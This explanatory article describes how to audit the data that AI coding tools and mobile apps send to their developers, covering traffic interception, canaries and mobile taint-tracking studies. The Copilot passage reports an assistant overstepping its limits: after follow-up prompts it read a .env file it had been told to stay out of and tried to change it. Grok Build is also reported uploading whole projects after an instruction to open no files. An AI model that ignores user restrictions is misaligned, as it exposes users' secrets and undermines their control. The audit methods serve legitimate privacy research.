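# Auditing what deployed AI tools send back to their developers

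## What do AI tools send back to their developers, and when is that hidden?

Most AI assistants run their large language model on remote servers, so the user's machine must send whatever the model works on to the developer, the company that makes the tool and runs the servers. The tool sends the user's question along with pieces of files, earlier messages, usage figures and crash reports. Auditing such a tool means finding out what it actually sends, then comparing that with what the developer told users and with what the job needed. The gap can be very large. In July 2026 the pseudonymous researcher cereblab recorded Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, uploading 5.10 GiB of a test project while its requests to the model came to 192 KB (*What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, 2026).

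### One request, step by step

OpenAI's coding agent Codex is a convenient case because its code is public and one of its engineers has described the traffic in detail. In an example from *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the user types seven words asking for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. Before the agent opens any files, the client (the program on the user's side) sends those words preceded by instructions for the model, a list of tools the model may call (running commands, searching the web), the rules on which folders the agent may change, any standing instructions the user has saved, and a note on the working environment. The note in Bolin's example contains only the name of the command shell and the path of the current folder, but the path includes the account name on the computer and the name of the project.

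Bolin calls all of this text the "prompt", but the everyday sense of the word works better for discussing privacy. Here, the prompt is what the user types, and the context is everything else sent to the model with it, including files, earlier messages, tool results and system instructions. People generally know what is in their prompts but are much less likely to know what is in the context.

The client then encrypts the package with TLS (Transport Layer Security, the protocol behind "https" web addresses) and sends it to OpenAI's server. TLS prevents anyone on the network in between from reading the contents, but the server decrypts them on arrival. OpenAI relies on Cloudflare, a separate network company, to decrypt data sent to its US and European regional addresses.

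At this point the model has the instruction but not the README, so it outputs a command that prints the file. The client runs the command on the user's machine, adds the file's text to the context and sends the request again. This is how files ordinarily leave a computer during agent work. The user may have approved the command or set the agent to run such commands without asking. The loop repeats until the model outputs a message for the user instead of a command.

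Each of these requests repeats everything before it, so the total data sent grows with the square of the conversation's length, as Bolin agrees. If each step adds 10 KB, 100 steps produce 1 MB of distinct material, but the client sends 10 KB × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 50 MB. Codex lowers the total by shortening the history when it gets too long. Still, an auditor who only counted bytes could easily mistake the repeated data for a leak.

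Codex resends the whole conversation with each request partly for privacy reasons. It could send only what is new if OpenAI's servers stored the rest, but some OpenAI customers have zero data retention agreements that rule this out. The programming interface from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also has the full conversation resent each time. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* also describes an alternative, still in beta, in which the server keeps the conversation and deletes it no more than an hour after its last use. This reduces the data sent over the network but means the developer stores more of it.

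Developers usually keep some data after an AI tool has answered. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI judges it reasonably necessary to prevent harm. The service that Codex calls also stores the responses themselves for at least 30 days unless the request or the customer's contract turns this off.

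### Why some transmission is unavoidable

A model in a data centre can explain a function only if the server receives the function's text and decrypts it. Coding agents obscure this slightly because they run in the user's own terminal and edit files in place. The Hacker News (2026) calls "local only" the wrong mental model for any of them. In cereblab's comparison, Grok Build uploaded a bundle of the whole project. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code did not, but both still send the files they open.

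Paying a model company directly does not necessarily shorten the route. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, lets users supply their own key for a model provider, yet Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* states that the requests still pass through Cursor's servers, where the company does the final assembly of the prompt. (SpaceX, which owns xAI, renamed this editor on November 30, 2026, and the new name is, confusingly, Grok Build, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The terminal program that cereblab tested continues as the editor's companion, according to Faisal (2026), in *Cursor Is Now Grok Build*. "Cursor" remains the clearer label for the editor.)

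Users who want to keep model requests on their own hardware have to run the model there. xAI pointed to this option when it published Grok Build's code in July 2026, in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*. Software engineers occasionally recommend it to each other too. In *Impossible to hide secret*, Akhond, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) collected 446 Reddit posts about security and privacy problems with AI coding tools. Of the 1,318 replies with usable advice, 94 suggested a local model.

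An AI tool can still send data to its developer when another company hosts the model. For example, Anthropic's customers can have Claude Code use a model hosted by Amazon or Google, but before the agent fetches a web page, it still sends the site's name to Anthropic, which checks it against a blocklist.

### Four kinds of upstream flow

An upstream flow is any data sent from the user's device or organisation to the developer or a company the developer chose. It helps to distinguish four kinds, because turning off one usually leaves the others on.

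The model request is the package just described. JetBrains' *Data Handling* gives a typical account of what the request contains, in this case for the company's AI Assistant, a plug-in for code editors: the typed prompt, pieces of the user's code, and details such as file types and the frameworks in use. JetBrains discloses that the request may also include "any other information that may be necessary" for context, but doesn't specify what that information is.

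Telemetry consists of automatic reports on how people use a program and how well it performs. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code reports speed, reliability and usage patterns to Anthropic, without code or file paths, and sends error reports to Sentry, a third-party company. Users can turn off each kind of report separately. Developers often produce such reports with an SDK (software development kit), ready-made code from another company that they build into their own app, commonly for analytics or advertising. Some developers use "telemetry" more broadly. The developer of the code editor Zed uses it for both usage and crash reports from the user's machine, which the user can disable, and data collected on Zed's servers when someone uses its hosted AI, which the user cannot disable while using that feature.

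Background copies and indexes are files, or material computed from files, that the client uploads without waiting for the model to need them. Cursor's index is the best documented example. If the user chooses to index a project, the client uploads the code in small chunks. The server turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When the request ends, the server drops the readable code but keeps the embeddings. According to Cursor's account, quoted in Willison (2025), when the user later asks a question, the server finds the nearest embeddings and returns the locations of the matching chunks in disguised form. The client then reads those lines from the local disk and uploads them so the model can answer. The relevant code is therefore uploaded twice, once for the index and once for the question. Willison was reminded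 of research on how much of a text can be reconstructed from its embeddings. If much of a short piece of code can be reconstructed this way, a promise to store no plaintext protects the code less than it seems to.

Server logs differ from the other items on the list because no further data leaves the user's machine when the developer writes them. They are included because they are a separate copy of what the user sent, kept for its own length of time, and because they can contain things the user never sent. For example, OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs may include the results of its automatic classifiers on a customer's text.

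Some of the alarm about AI tools comes from confusing these kinds of traffic. One Reddit user in Akhond and colleagues' collection routed the traffic of the editor VS Code through a proxy, with telemetry switched off, and saw it send the open file along with every other file. If the AI features were on, the open file may have been part of an ordinary model request, which a telemetry switch does not control. The other files are harder to explain that way. This is a single user's report, so it is weak evidence either way.

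### When a flow is hidden

A data flow is hidden if the developer did not disclose it, if it contradicts a setting or an instruction, or if it goes well beyond what the task needs. Most cases are more mixed than Grok Build's upload, which did badly on all three counts. The setup materials that cereblab read did not mention the upload, it went ahead after an instruction to open no files, and it was thousands of times larger than the model requests.

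One example of a hidden data flow involves GitHub's assistant Copilot. Akhond and colleagues followed up a user's complaint by configuring Copilot to stay out of a project's .env file, where software engineers often keep passwords and keys, and then asking for help with a failing database connection. After two rounds of follow-up prompts, Copilot read the file anyway and tried to change it. It is well known that a cloud coding agent sends what it reads, and a database password is relevant to a database fault, so the flow is hidden only because Copilot broke the user's restriction.

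Claude Code's check on website names is an arguable case. Anthropic discloses the check, which sends only the site's name, not the full address or the page. But Claude Code's switch for turning off "nonessential traffic" doesn't stop the check, which has a separate switch. Users who read the documentation would know this, but those who relied on the name "nonessential traffic" would not. Calling this flow hidden seems too harsh, though it would be a fair finding in an audit.

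Whether a data flow goes beyond the task depends on how the task is defined. Cursor indexes far more code than any one question needs, but the index lets the assistant search the whole project, and the user chose it. Claude Code on the web copies an entire repository (a project's files with their history) to a machine that Anthropic runs. That is as much of the project as Grok Build took, but it shouldn't be called hidden, because the user asked for the work to happen there. Consent can also widen the task. JetBrains collects full conversations with the model, and may train its own models on them, but only from users who turn the option on. The assistant doesn't need this data to answer questions, but users who knowingly turn the option on have made improving the product part of the task. A setting that is on by default and described only in the terms of service is weaker evidence of consent.

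Disclosure can also be partial. *Can You Trust Your Copilot?* (2025), a comparison of coding assistants' privacy practices, argues that long, jargon-laden legal documents keep software engineers from learning which tool they can trust with confidential code. Of the 194 Reddit posts about privacy that Akhond and colleagues analysed, 45.9% concerned a lack of clear information about data use, while 11.9% described unauthorised transmission or collection. These percentages show what people complain about on a forum, not how often these problems occur. In Grok Build's case, xAI did have a policy that mentioned using data to improve its models, but cereblab replied that a broad statement about training does not document a particular upload, which seems right. A reasonable standard is whether someone who had read the tool's own documentation could have predicted the data flow. Developers can also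 mislead users about what a tool sends. The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI's cloud* (2026) reports that xAI had marketed the tool with the claim that nothing from the user's codebase reached its servers during a session.

A data flow can do harm even when it isn't hidden. Samsung banned ChatGPT after employees leaked confidential code by entering it into the chat themselves.

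Theft by outsiders who break into a developer's servers or a user's account is a different problem, because the developer did not design that flow of data. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page to steer the model, is also separate. Akhond and colleagues class it as a security issue rather than a privacy one.

### Transmission, retention, access and training

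Data is transmitted when the client sends it, retained when the developer stores it, accessed when people or programs read it, and used for training when a model learns from it. The most common mistake in arguments about AI privacy is treating evidence about one of these steps as evidence about the next.

OpenAI may keep customers' API data even when it does not train on it. Its table of API services lists "No" under training for every service, because OpenAI does not train on this data unless the customer opts in. Retention varies by service. OpenAI keeps nothing from audio transcription, keeps abuse monitoring logs from an ordinary chat request for up to 30 days, and keeps a stored conversation until the customer deletes it.

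The same holds for people who use Claude Code on a personal plan. Anthropic keeps their data for five years if they allow it to train on the data, and for 30 days if they refuse. Claude Code also sometimes asks whether Anthropic may look at the transcript of a session. If the user agrees, people at Anthropic can read the transcript, and the company keeps it for up to six months and promises not to train on it.

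The four also do not always happen in order. Under one of its arrangements for sensitive customers, OpenAI keeps their text in encrypted logs but excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise, so the text is retained without access by people. When Cursor's Privacy Mode is on, the companies that supply its models agree not to store prompts, but they may run classifiers over them. If a prompt sets off an abuse detector, they may then store it for investigation, so a program's access comes before retention and leads to it.

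xAI's response to cereblab shows why the distinction matters in a dispute. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it never retained code from customers with zero data retention agreements. The capture had shown something else, that the client transmitted whole projects from an ordinary consumer account. Both statements can be true. For their part, cereblab had turned off the "Improve the model" setting, watched the upload continue, and listed training among the things that the test did not prove. The setting may have done exactly what it was for. It governed training, and the upload was a matter of transmission and storage.

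Ruling out an earlier one of the four can rule out later ones. If data never left the machine, the developer cannot have stored it, shown it to staff or used it to train its next model. Proof that data was sent, however, establishes very little about what happened to it afterward. Even after xAI had stopped the uploads and promised to delete the data it had, Axios could not establish how long the company had stored the data, whether anyone had accessed it, or how customers could verify the deletion.

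## What have audits of mobile apps and SDKs taught?

Most of the methods for finding out what AI tools send to their developers come from audits of smartphone apps. Researchers worked mainly on Android, where they could unpack an app and modify the operating system. Android apps need permission to read data such as the user's location, but that permission doesn't control where they send the data afterward. As Enck, Gilbert and colleagues pointed out in *TaintDroid* (2010), a user who let an app read her location could not tell whether it went to a map service, an advertiser or the app's own developer.

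### Following data through a running phone

TaintDroid was a modified version of Android that labeled sensitive data and followed the labels, a technique known as taint tracking. When the location service produced the phone's coordinates, for example, TaintDroid tagged them as "location". Android apps of the time ran in an interpreter, a program that carries out an app's instructions one by one, and TaintDroid modified the interpreter to copy tags along with values. If an app added a tagged number to an untagged one, the result got the same tag. Each tag had 32 bits, one for each kind of data, so a single value could carry several labels. Files and messages between apps carried tags too. When an app passed tagged data to the function that sends it over the network, TaintDroid logged the kind of data, the app and the destination.

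Enck and colleagues ran TaintDroid on 30 popular apps, chosen at random from those that used location, the camera or the microphone. It flagged 105 transmissions of tagged data, but the researchers had to judge whether each was legitimate. They considered 37 clearly legitimate and the other 68, from 20 apps, potential misuse. Fifteen apps sent the user's location to advertising servers. In 2012 the team tested updated versions of the 20 of the original 30 apps that still existed and found that a similar fraction used data suspiciously.

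TaintDroid only follows data that an app copies directly. Suppose an app has the rule "if the first digit of the phone number is 4, send the letter D". The app never copies the digit into the message, so the letter has no tag, but whoever receives it learns the digit. Tagging everything that a sensitive value might have influenced would catch this, but it would also cause many false alarms. Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2014), in a longer paper also called *TaintDroid*, report a milder version of the false alarm problem. Part of the subscriber number on a SIM card is also used as a network setting, so tagging the number caused tags to spread to unrelated data. They also note that TaintDroid loses track of data once it leaves the phone.

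### Reading code and watching traffic

Static analysis examines an app's code without running it. *Mobile App Analysis in the New Era* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses FlowDroid, a tool from 2014, as its example of an established static method. FlowDroid unpacks the app, translates its code into a simpler form and works out which functions can call which others. It then marks functions that return sensitive data as sources and functions that send data out as sinks, and searches for any path from a source to a sink. Android apps are harder to analyze this way because they have no single starting point. The system calls different pieces of an app when the user opens a screen, takes a phone call or presses a button. FlowDroid therefore builds an artificial main program that calls the pieces in the orders the system allows.

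Static analysis covers parts of the app that no tester would think to trigger. It also reports code paths that never run in practice, so *50 Ways to Leak Your Data* (Reardon, Feal and colleagues, 2019) describes the result as an upper bound on what an app does. The result is no longer an upper bound if some of the code isn't there to read, and about 30% of apps load some code while running, according to research that Reardon and colleagues cite. Wu and colleagues add that popular frameworks for writing one app for several systems, such as React Native and Flutter, package its logic in forms that traditional tools struggle to analyze, and that more and more companies deliberately disguise their code.

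Traffic observation examines what leaves the phone rather than the app's code. Lumen, the best-known tool of this kind, is an Android app that volunteers ran on their own phones. Reardon and colleagues describe a monitor that works the same way. It runs on the phone and registers as its virtual private network (VPN), so Android passes it all traffic. It reassembles the packets into connections and looks up which app opened each one. To read encrypted traffic, it adds its own certificate to those the phone trusts and poses as the server, a form of TLS interception. Researchers used Lumen to collect traffic from almost 15,000 apps and identified more than 2,000 advertising and tracking services, according to *What's On Your Mind?* (Georgiou, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

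Monitoring on users' phones captures real traffic, but only from what the users happened to do. An app can also defeat the interception by accepting only one specific certificate, a practice called pinning. If an app sends data to its developer's server, and the server passes it on to someone else, the monitor records only the first transfer.

### Getting data without permission

Reardon and colleagues combined the methods on a much larger scale, running 252,864 versions of 88,113 Android apps on about a dozen phones. A program tapped and swiped at random in each app for ten minutes while modified system software logged the files the app opened and the data it sent. The researchers had recorded each phone's identifiers and location beforehand, and they searched the traffic for those values, including in common encodings and as hashes (fixed-length codes computed from a value). Some SDKs had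 disguised their data further, for instance by encoding it as text and then reversing the text. Whenever the team worked out a new disguise, they added it to their decoder and searched all the traffic again.

The researchers then picked out the cases in which an app had sent data it had no permission to read. An app could get such data through a side channel, which is an unguarded route to the same data, or through a covert channel, in which an app that has the permission passes the data to one that lacks it. For each pattern, they studied one example's code by hand to see how it got the data, then searched the whole collection for the same code.

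A map SDK from the Chinese company Baidu contained one of the covert channels. Disney's guide app for its Hong Kong park included this SDK, and the researchers saw the app send Baidu the phone's IMEI, a number that identifies the handset and that the owner cannot easily change. The app had no permission to read the IMEI. When any app with the SDK does have permission, the SDK reads the IMEI and writes it to a hidden file in storage that apps share. The SDK can then read the file from inside apps that lack the permission. The SDK encrypts the file, but every copy uses the same key, "baiducid20121203" written backwards. To confirm the mechanism, the researchers put made-up values in the file and watched the SDK send those to Baidu.

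They caught eight apps doing this. The key appeared in the code of 153 apps, most of which already had permission to read the IMEI. The 20 without that permission could get the IMEI only through the file, and those 20 had at least 700 million installs in total.

The counts for the game engine Unity differ even more. Unity's code used a little-known system call to get the hardware address of the phone's network card. The researchers saw 42 apps send Unity this address without the required permission. They found the code in 12,408 apps, but only 748 of those lacked the permission. All three numbers are accurate, but an audit that reported only the largest would mislead readers.

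Some of the behaviour is hard to explain innocently. An SDK from the advertising company OpenX first requested the address of the Wi-Fi router, which can reveal where the user is, in the approved way. It read the address from an unprotected system table only after Android had refused. Other cases were false alarms. Most of the seventy apps that appeared to send the phone's location without permission had received it from advertising companies, which had probably estimated it from the phone's internet address. The estimates were much less precise when Reardon and colleagues repeated the test in another place. The photo app Shutterfly did send exact coordinates, taken from data stored inside the user's pictures, though the researchers accept that it may not have meant to get around the permission.

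### A link made inside the phone

In June 2025 researchers disclosed a channel that audits like these were poorly suited to finding. Android keeps apps separate from one another and from the web browser, but a phone can open a network connection to itself through the address 127.0.0.1, known as localhost. Apps can listen for connections at this address without any permission, as Girish, Acar and colleagues noted in their slides *Covert Web-to-App Tracking via Localhost on Android* (2025).

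Meta's method relied on the Pixel, a tracking script that many website owners add to their pages. When a phone's browser loaded such a page, the script sent the browser's tracking identifier to localhost, where the Facebook or Instagram app was listening. Aniketh Girish, one of the researchers, explained in an account by IMDEA Networks, a Madrid research institute, that the app linked the identifier to the user's logged-in account and passed it to Meta's servers. The Russian search company Yandex instead used an SDK in its apps, which received the web tracking data, added identifiers such as the phone's advertising ID and returned the result to the script on the web page. TechSpot's *Meta and Yandex bypassed Android privacy to link anonymous web browsing* reports that the linking worked even in private browsing mode.

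Daring Fireball's *Meta and Yandex Have Both Been De-Anonymizing Android Users* (2025) dates Meta's use of the technique to September 2024 and Yandex's to 2017. Yandex had therefore been doing it for about eight years, including when Reardon and colleagues studied 88,000 apps. They ran the apps one at a time, so they were unlikely to trigger a flow that needs a browser and an app running together. Monitoring only the phone's internet connection would also have missed the first step, which never leaves the phone. *Bridges to Self* (Vlummens, Girish and colleagues, 2026) documented the practice by visiting large numbers of websites from the United States and the EU and analysing the apps.

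After the disclosure, Meta's apps stopped using the method, and Yandex promised to stop too. Android Authority (2025) published a company's pledge to remove the feature from its apps and its statement that it was in contact with Google about the app store's rules. Publicity was enough to bring this about without a new law or court order, at least for a practice that the companies could hardly defend as something users had chosen.

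### Checking policies and store labels

Auditors also compare what apps do with what their developers disclose. On Google Play, they can check the privacy policy and the Data Safety label, which appears on the app's store page and lists what the app collects and what it shares with third parties. Developers fill in the label themselves.

Khatun, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Divergence*, compared the privacy policies and labels of 6,051 Android apps. They used a language model to determine from each policy whether the app collected each of 14 kinds of data and whether it shared them, then checked the answers against the label. Policy and label differed on 33% of the answers about collection and 31% of those about sharing, and over 90% of apps had at least one mismatch. Usually, the label omitted something disclosed in the policy. For sharing, this happened in 26% of all comparisons,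 while the reverse happened in 5%.

Even these figures overstate the agreement between labels and policies, since both often say "no" about data that few apps handle. Khatun and colleagues therefore also calculated Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was about 0.31 for collection and 0.16 for sharing. The sharing result may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers assumed that a policy's vague mention of sharing covered everything the app collected. They report that sharing still came out worse than collection when they treated such cases differently.

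Part of the disagreement comes from Google's rules, which let a developer leave a transfer off the "shared" list if the recipient is a service provider that handles the data only on the developer's behalf. An app can thus carry the label "No data shared with third parties" while sending data to an outside analytics company. An app that passes users' messages to a model provider on similar terms could presumably do the same. The study compares two statements by the same company, so it counts them as consistent if both leave out the same flow, and finding that flow requires looking at the app.

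In July and August 2026, Georgiou and colleagues checked whether the privacy policies of 25 Android mental health and life-coaching apps named the trackers embedded in them. They searched each app's code for tracker SDKs and permissions, and captured traffic from the 20 apps they could use without an access code from an employer or clinic. Two language models extracted claims from the privacy policies, and the researchers checked the results against their own reading. In 24 of the 25 apps, the policy left out at least one tracker. Across all the apps, the policies named 19 of 127 embedded trackers. The policy for Talkie, an AI companion app, named none of its 21 trackers.

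That is a strict test, because European data protection law lets companies list "categories of recipients" instead of naming each one. Official guidance prefers names, but an unnamed tracker is not automatically a violation. A crash reporter is also much less intrusive than an advertising network. Still, the researchers recorded 77 cases of an app contacting a tracking service while they were using it, and 32 of those involved advertising or measuring its results. Someone using a therapy app probably wouldn't expect that.

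The finding most relevant to AI tools is that the policies of 14 of the 25 apps mention sending user data to third-party AI providers, but only five name the providers. The other nine use phrases such as "AI services". Three other apps (Talkie, Ash and Neurofit) offer an AI chatbot as their main feature without mentioning third-party AI processing. They may run their own models, but the researchers could not tell, because when an app contacts its model provider through its own server, they can see only that server.

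They got a partial view in two cases. Rocky, a coaching app, sent the text of each coaching message straight from the phone to Amazon's speech service to be read aloud, but its policy mentions neither Amazon nor speech synthesis. Rosebud, a journaling app, downloaded a list of the models it uses, which included one from Google, but its policy names only OpenAI, Anthropic and Groq. The list shows that the Google model was available to Rosebud, but not that any particular journal entry was sent to it.

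The researchers contacted all 25 developers in November 2026, and three replied within four days. Hapday updated its policy to name its trackers and its AI providers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Limbic explained that its app never uses the microphone, and that a customer-support SDK had added the permission when the company built the app. Limbic's reply adds a useful caveat to the study's finding that, of the 21 apps that request camera or microphone access, 11 have policies that fail to mention at least one of those permissions. An app can request access it never uses, and its developer may not have noticed the request.

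### What carries over to AI tools

A clean traffic capture shows only that nothing suspicious happened during the test. This matters more for an AI agent than for a phone app, because the model chooses which files to open and may choose differently next time. Results also go out of date. Google Play updated seven of the mental health apps between the researchers' first download and their tests, and developers can change AI clients just as easily. The OpenX case suggests testing a tool after refusing it something, because access that continues after a refusal is better evidence of a problem than access that nobody tried to prevent. For example, cereblab switched off "Improve the model" before watching Grok Build's traffic.

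Auditors also have to identify which program sent each piece of traffic. *Bad Diagnosis* (Myers, De Carli and colleagues, 2026), a study of 10,688 health apps, found that Google's background services on the phone were sending identifiers that auditors could wrongly attribute to the app. Filtering out that traffic cut false positives in the network data by 74.6%. Audits of coding agents need the same care, because these agents constantly start other programs that make their own connections.

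The search method used in mobile audits doesn't carry over to AI tools. Myers and colleagues searched for nine identifiers, such as the advertising ID and the IMEI, in plain form and in common encodings and hashes. This works because each identifier has an exact value that the auditor knows before the test starts. Hashing does little to hide an identifier. OpenX sent only a hash of the router's address, but anyone who has the address can compute the same hash, and an ordinary computer can hash every possible address in minutes.

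An AI tool's main payload is free text. A message about a divorce or a page of payroll code has no fixed value, so it won't appear on a list of identifiers to search for, and the client may shorten it, summarise it or convert it into embeddings before sending it. Finding the user's text in the traffic also isn't suspicious in itself, because the text has to reach the model for the tool to work. By contrast, an IMEI sent by an app that has no permission to read it is evidence of a problem wherever it goes.

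Planting a canary, a unique fake phrase, gives auditors an exact string to search for. Georgiou and colleagues typed "PURPLE-CANARY-1234" into the apps that offered a chat and found it in the traffic of all five whose encryption they could bypass. Each app was sending the phrase to its own servers, as an AI app normally would with a message. But a canary traces only the text the auditor planted, so it can't reveal other files and messages that a client may have sent along with it.

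## How can you find out what an AI tool sends?

Anyone can audit an AI tool on their own computer with free software. The auditor puts a proxy between the tool and its servers, decrypts the traffic there, and searches it for data that had no reason to leave. cereblab did this to Grok Build. Pye, in *What data do coding agents send, and where to?*, did it to seven coding agents in 2025, working for Chaser Systems, a company that sells network firewalls. Their methods combine into one procedure:

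1. Start with a clean machine and a throwaway account. A virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) works well. The capture will contain everything the tool sends, including login tokens, so use an invented project with fake passwords. Between runs, delete the tool's settings and cache files, because leftovers from one run can change the next.
2. Record the tool's exact version and a hash of the program file, and turn off automatic updates. With the hash, someone else can confirm that they have the same program. One reader of cereblab's post did this on a second machine.
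3. Plant a different canary in each kind of file that the tool might send.
4. Make the machine trust the proxy's certificate, so that the proxy can decrypt the traffic.
5. Route all of the machine's traffic through the proxy, and start recording before the tool's first launch. One editor in Pye's test reported its first launch before he could reach the switch that turns such reports off.
6. Run a fixed script of tasks, with the same prompts in the same order and, if possible, the same model. Pye had each agent explore a small Flappy Bird game, add a leaderboard using a database password stored in a file, push the changes to GitHub and upload a test report to a public file-sharing site. He then asked for two things outside the project: the identity of the machine's Amazon cloud account and the contents of its credentials file.
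7. Save the full body of every request, together with its destination, time and status code. The body is evidence of what the client sent, and a status code of 200 is evidence that the server accepted it. cereblab saved one request containing a fake password without its status code, and had to establish acceptance from a different upload.
8. Change one setting and repeat everything.

Some traffic will come from the script itself. Pye's charts exclude the sites that his prompts made the agents visit, such as GitHub and the public index of Python packages.

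### Getting between the tool and its server

TLS is meant to prevent this kind of interception. The server presents a certificate, a signed file that ties its name to an encryption key, and the client accepts only certificates signed by an authority on its list. A proxy gets around this by acting as an authority itself. cereblab and Pye used the free program mitmproxy, and mitmproxy's *About Certificates* explains how it works. When first started, mitmproxy creates its own authority, which the auditor adds to the machine's list. When the client connects to a server, mitmproxy pauses the connection, fetches the server's real certificate, copies the names into a new certificate and signs it. The client then has an encrypted connection to mitmproxy, which has a second one to the server, so the auditor can read the traffic in mitmproxy.

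Adding the certificate once is often not enough, because programs keep separate lists of trusted authorities. Pye reports "a lot of trial and error". Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI found the certificate through two environment variables (values that a terminal passes to the programs it starts). Zed used the system's list. Cursor needed the system's list and two changes to its network settings.

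Programs that use certificate pinning accept only the real server's certificate, so they reject the proxy's even when the machine trusts it. Pinning protects users whose machines have come to trust a false certificate authority, so it isn't a sign that the developer has something to hide. mitmproxy's *Ignoring Domains* lists the Twitter app, Windows Update and Apple's App Store as examples of software that fails under interception. The auditor can modify the program to remove the check (free tools exist for phone apps), or let the connection through and record only its destination and size. Grok Build did not pin its certificates.

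Auditors can also get around pinning by copying data on the machine before the program encrypts it. Linux's eBPF lets an administrator attach small monitoring programs to running software. *AgentLoupe* (2026) uses eBPF to copy whatever an agent passes to SSL_write, the library function that encrypts outgoing data, and whatever comes back from SSL_read, which decrypts incoming data. This needs no proxy, so the agent has no false certificate to reject. AgentLoupe also records which files the agent opens and which programs it starts, so an auditor can match the opening of a file with the request that sent its contents. *AgentSight* (2025) takes the same approach. The method requires finding the right place to attach in each agent. AgentLoupe also keeps at most about 128 KiB of each captured record, so it suits prompts better than large uploads.

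Decryption only helps with traffic that reaches the proxy. The simplest way to route traffic there is to set the tool to use the proxy, as cereblab did with an environment variable. But an AI tool may consist of several programs, and any of them can ignore the setting. Pye found that parts of the editors with built-in agents, such as the extension marketplace or the agent itself, did not follow it. Their traffic would have gone straight to the internet, and the capture would have shown no sign of it.

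A transparent proxy doesn't depend on the tool's cooperation. mitmproxy's *Transparent Proxying* explains that the network redirects the connections, so the client needs no configuration. Pye set this up with three isolated compartments on a Linux laptop, one for the coding agent alone, one for the proxy, and one for the DNS resolver, which looks up the numerical addresses behind domain names. The agent's compartment could reach the internet only through the proxy. Anything arriving from that compartment came from the agent or a program it had started. mitmproxy's *Proxy Modes* describes an easier option that captures a single named program on the same machine. On Linux, this option fails for most containers (isolated environments in which software engineers often run agents), and it doesn't work under WSL, the Linux system inside Windows.

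A redirection rule written for TCP will miss QUIC, a newer protocol that carries web traffic over UDP. *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026) blocked UDP on port 443 so that clients such as Claude Desktop could not use QUIC to bypass the proxy. It also recorded the raw packets and merged them with the decrypted requests into one timeline. This is worth doing in a small audit too, because a connection that appears only in the packet record is one the proxy failed to read.

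### A worked example with two canaries

Suppose a test project contains the files notes.txt and sealed.txt. The auditor generates a random 8-byte marker for each file and writes each marker as 16 hexadecimal characters. The marker 9f3c61d07ab2e845 goes into notes.txt and 41e8b70c5d92fa36 into sealed.txt. The prompt is "Summarise notes.txt. Do not open any other file." After the run, the auditor searches every saved request for both markers.

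| Marker from notes.txt | Marker from sealed.txt | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Not found | No sign that the tool sent more than the task needed |
| Found | Found | The tool sent a file that the user had put off limits |
| Not found | Not found | The capture or the search failed, so the run proves nothing |
| Not found | Found | The tool sent the forbidden file, and the capture is incomplete |

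The marker in notes.txt shows whether the audit can detect what the tool sends. A cloud tool can't summarise the file without sending it, so if that marker is missing, the absence of the sealed.txt marker is not evidence that sealed.txt stayed on the machine. If the sealed.txt marker does appear, the auditor should check which request contains it. Finding it in a model request means that the agent opened the file against instructions, but if it is in a separate upload, the client may have copied the file without involving the model, as Grok Build's did.

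The markers should go in the files' contents and not their names, because an agent that only lists a folder will send the names. It also helps to plant markers in more kinds of files. cereblab did not test a file that the project's version control ignores, so it could make no claim about such files. A marker in a file that the auditor has since deleted would test whether the tool uploads the project's history. Fake secrets should be shaped like real keys. cereblab's looked like ordinary words after "API_KEY=", which was enough to show that Grok Build sent that file unredacted, but not to rule out a filter that removes strings shaped like real keys.

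A match is extremely unlikely to be a coincidence. Eight random bytes can take 2⁶⁴ values, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A capture of 5 GB has about 5 × 10⁹ positions where an 8-byte string could start, so it contains at most that many different ones. The chance that a randomly chosen marker is among them is at most

(5 × 10⁹) / (1.8 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 3 in 10 billion. This holds whatever the traffic contains, provided the auditor really chose the marker at random. Writing it as 16 characters doesn't change the limit, because there are still 2⁶⁴ possible markers and no more places to find one. Of course, a match could still have a boring explanation, such as the auditor having pasted the marker into the prompt.

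### Searching for disguised copies

A plain search finds the marker only if the client sent it as plain text. Auditors can also search for its encoded and hashed forms, as Reardon and colleagues did with phone identifiers. *Is Your Wallet Snitching On You?* (2023) used this method to find cryptocurrency wallet addresses leaking from websites and browser extensions. The researchers applied many encodings and hashes to each address, in up to three layers, and searched for every resulting string. *Every Keystroke You Make* (2025), which studies text that people type into web forms, lists 29 transformations: 15 hashes and checksums, eight encodings and six compression formats.

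Applying all 29 in up to three layers would give 29 + 29² + 29³ = 25,259 strings for each marker, which is a small job for a computer. The risk of an accidental match would rise to about 7 in a million, as long as the disguised strings vary as much as the markers do. Checksums vary less. CRC32, which is on the list, is only 4 bytes long, so 5 GB of random data would contain any particular value about once by chance. An auditor searching a large capture should ignore a match that short unless something else supports it.

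The technique works best for short values that a program sends on their own, like an email address, and less well for files. The hash of a file that contains a marker is unrelated to the hash of the marker, so hashing the marker in advance doesn't help. Base64, a common way of turning data into text, works on groups of three bytes, so the marker has three possible encoded forms depending on where in the file it falls. Compression mixes the marker with the surrounding text, so the auditor has to unpack each upload before searching it. In cereblab's first test with a forbidden file, a search of the captured requests didn't find the marker. In a later run, cereblab captured a complete bundle of a project, rebuilt the project from it with the version control program Git, and found the marker in a file that the prompt had told the agent not to open.

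*Every Keystroke You Make* describes its results as a lower bound, because trackers can mix a secret value into the data before hashing it or use a method not on the list. An AI client could likewise encrypt data a second time before sending it, and the search would then fail no matter how many strings the auditor tried.

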